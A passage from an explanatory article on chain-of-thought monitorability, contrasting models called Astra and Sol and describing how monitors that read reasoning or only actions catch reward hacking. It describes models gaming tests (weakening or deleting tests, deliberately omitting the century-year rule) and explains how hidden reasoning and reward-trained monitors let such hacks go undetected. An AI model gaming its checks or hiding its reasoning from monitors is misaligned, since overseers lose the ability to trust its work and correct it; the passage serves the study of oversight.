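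Korbak and Pachocki had both helped write the warning that critics now cited, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper, by researchers from several organisations, called the ability to read models' reasoning fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was diminishing.

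Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether a model behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that reduction could reflect misbehaviour the monitors missed, but probably not all of it, since Korbak reports that monitors that read both reasoning and actions still work reliably on Astra.

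### No grader to fool, or no monitor to notice

Hidden reasoning is easiest to defend in the proposer's plan for tasks such as writing jokes, where the model only imitates good answers. Because people don't judge its attempts, the model would gain nothing by fooling them. There is little reward hacking for a monitor to catch during such training, so losing readable reasoning matters less.

This protection lasts only as long as developers avoid graders. *Countdown-Code* shows how it could fail. Its models imitated examples that included a few hacks, which had almost no visible effect until reinforcement learning began. A latent reasoner trained on good answers could similarly look safe until its developers turned it into an agent, which requires a reward.

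Training reinforces an undetected hack just as it reinforces an honest success. In the two-turn example, weakening the tests always earned a reward of 1, and honest work succeeded 20% of the time. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 0 whenever a monitor catches the hack. With the 95% detection rate that Baker and colleagues measured for a monitor that reads reasoning, the hack earns 0.05 on average, less than the 0.2 from honest work, so training would make the hack rarer. With the 60% rate for a monitor that sees only actions, the hack earns 0.4 on average, so training would make it more common.

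The 95% rate would not last, though, because this developer has put the monitor's verdict into the reward. It is safer to use the monitor to find the fault in the exercise and then repair it. The repair removes the reward for every later attempt at that hack, detected or not. OpenAI did this during the training run that Baker and colleagues watched, and the two widespread hacks each declined quickly after the repair. Baker and colleagues warn that repairing only the faults a monitor finds could still slightly favour the hacks it misses, but they had seen no evidence of this.

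Some hacks can be caught without reading the agent's reasoning. A program can compare the test files before and after the calendar exercise and detect a deleted test every time. Hidden reasoning is a greater danger when the same action could be honest or dishonest. If the agent leaves out the rule for century years because the tests don't check it, its code looks like an honest mistake, and only its reasoning could show that it knew the rule.
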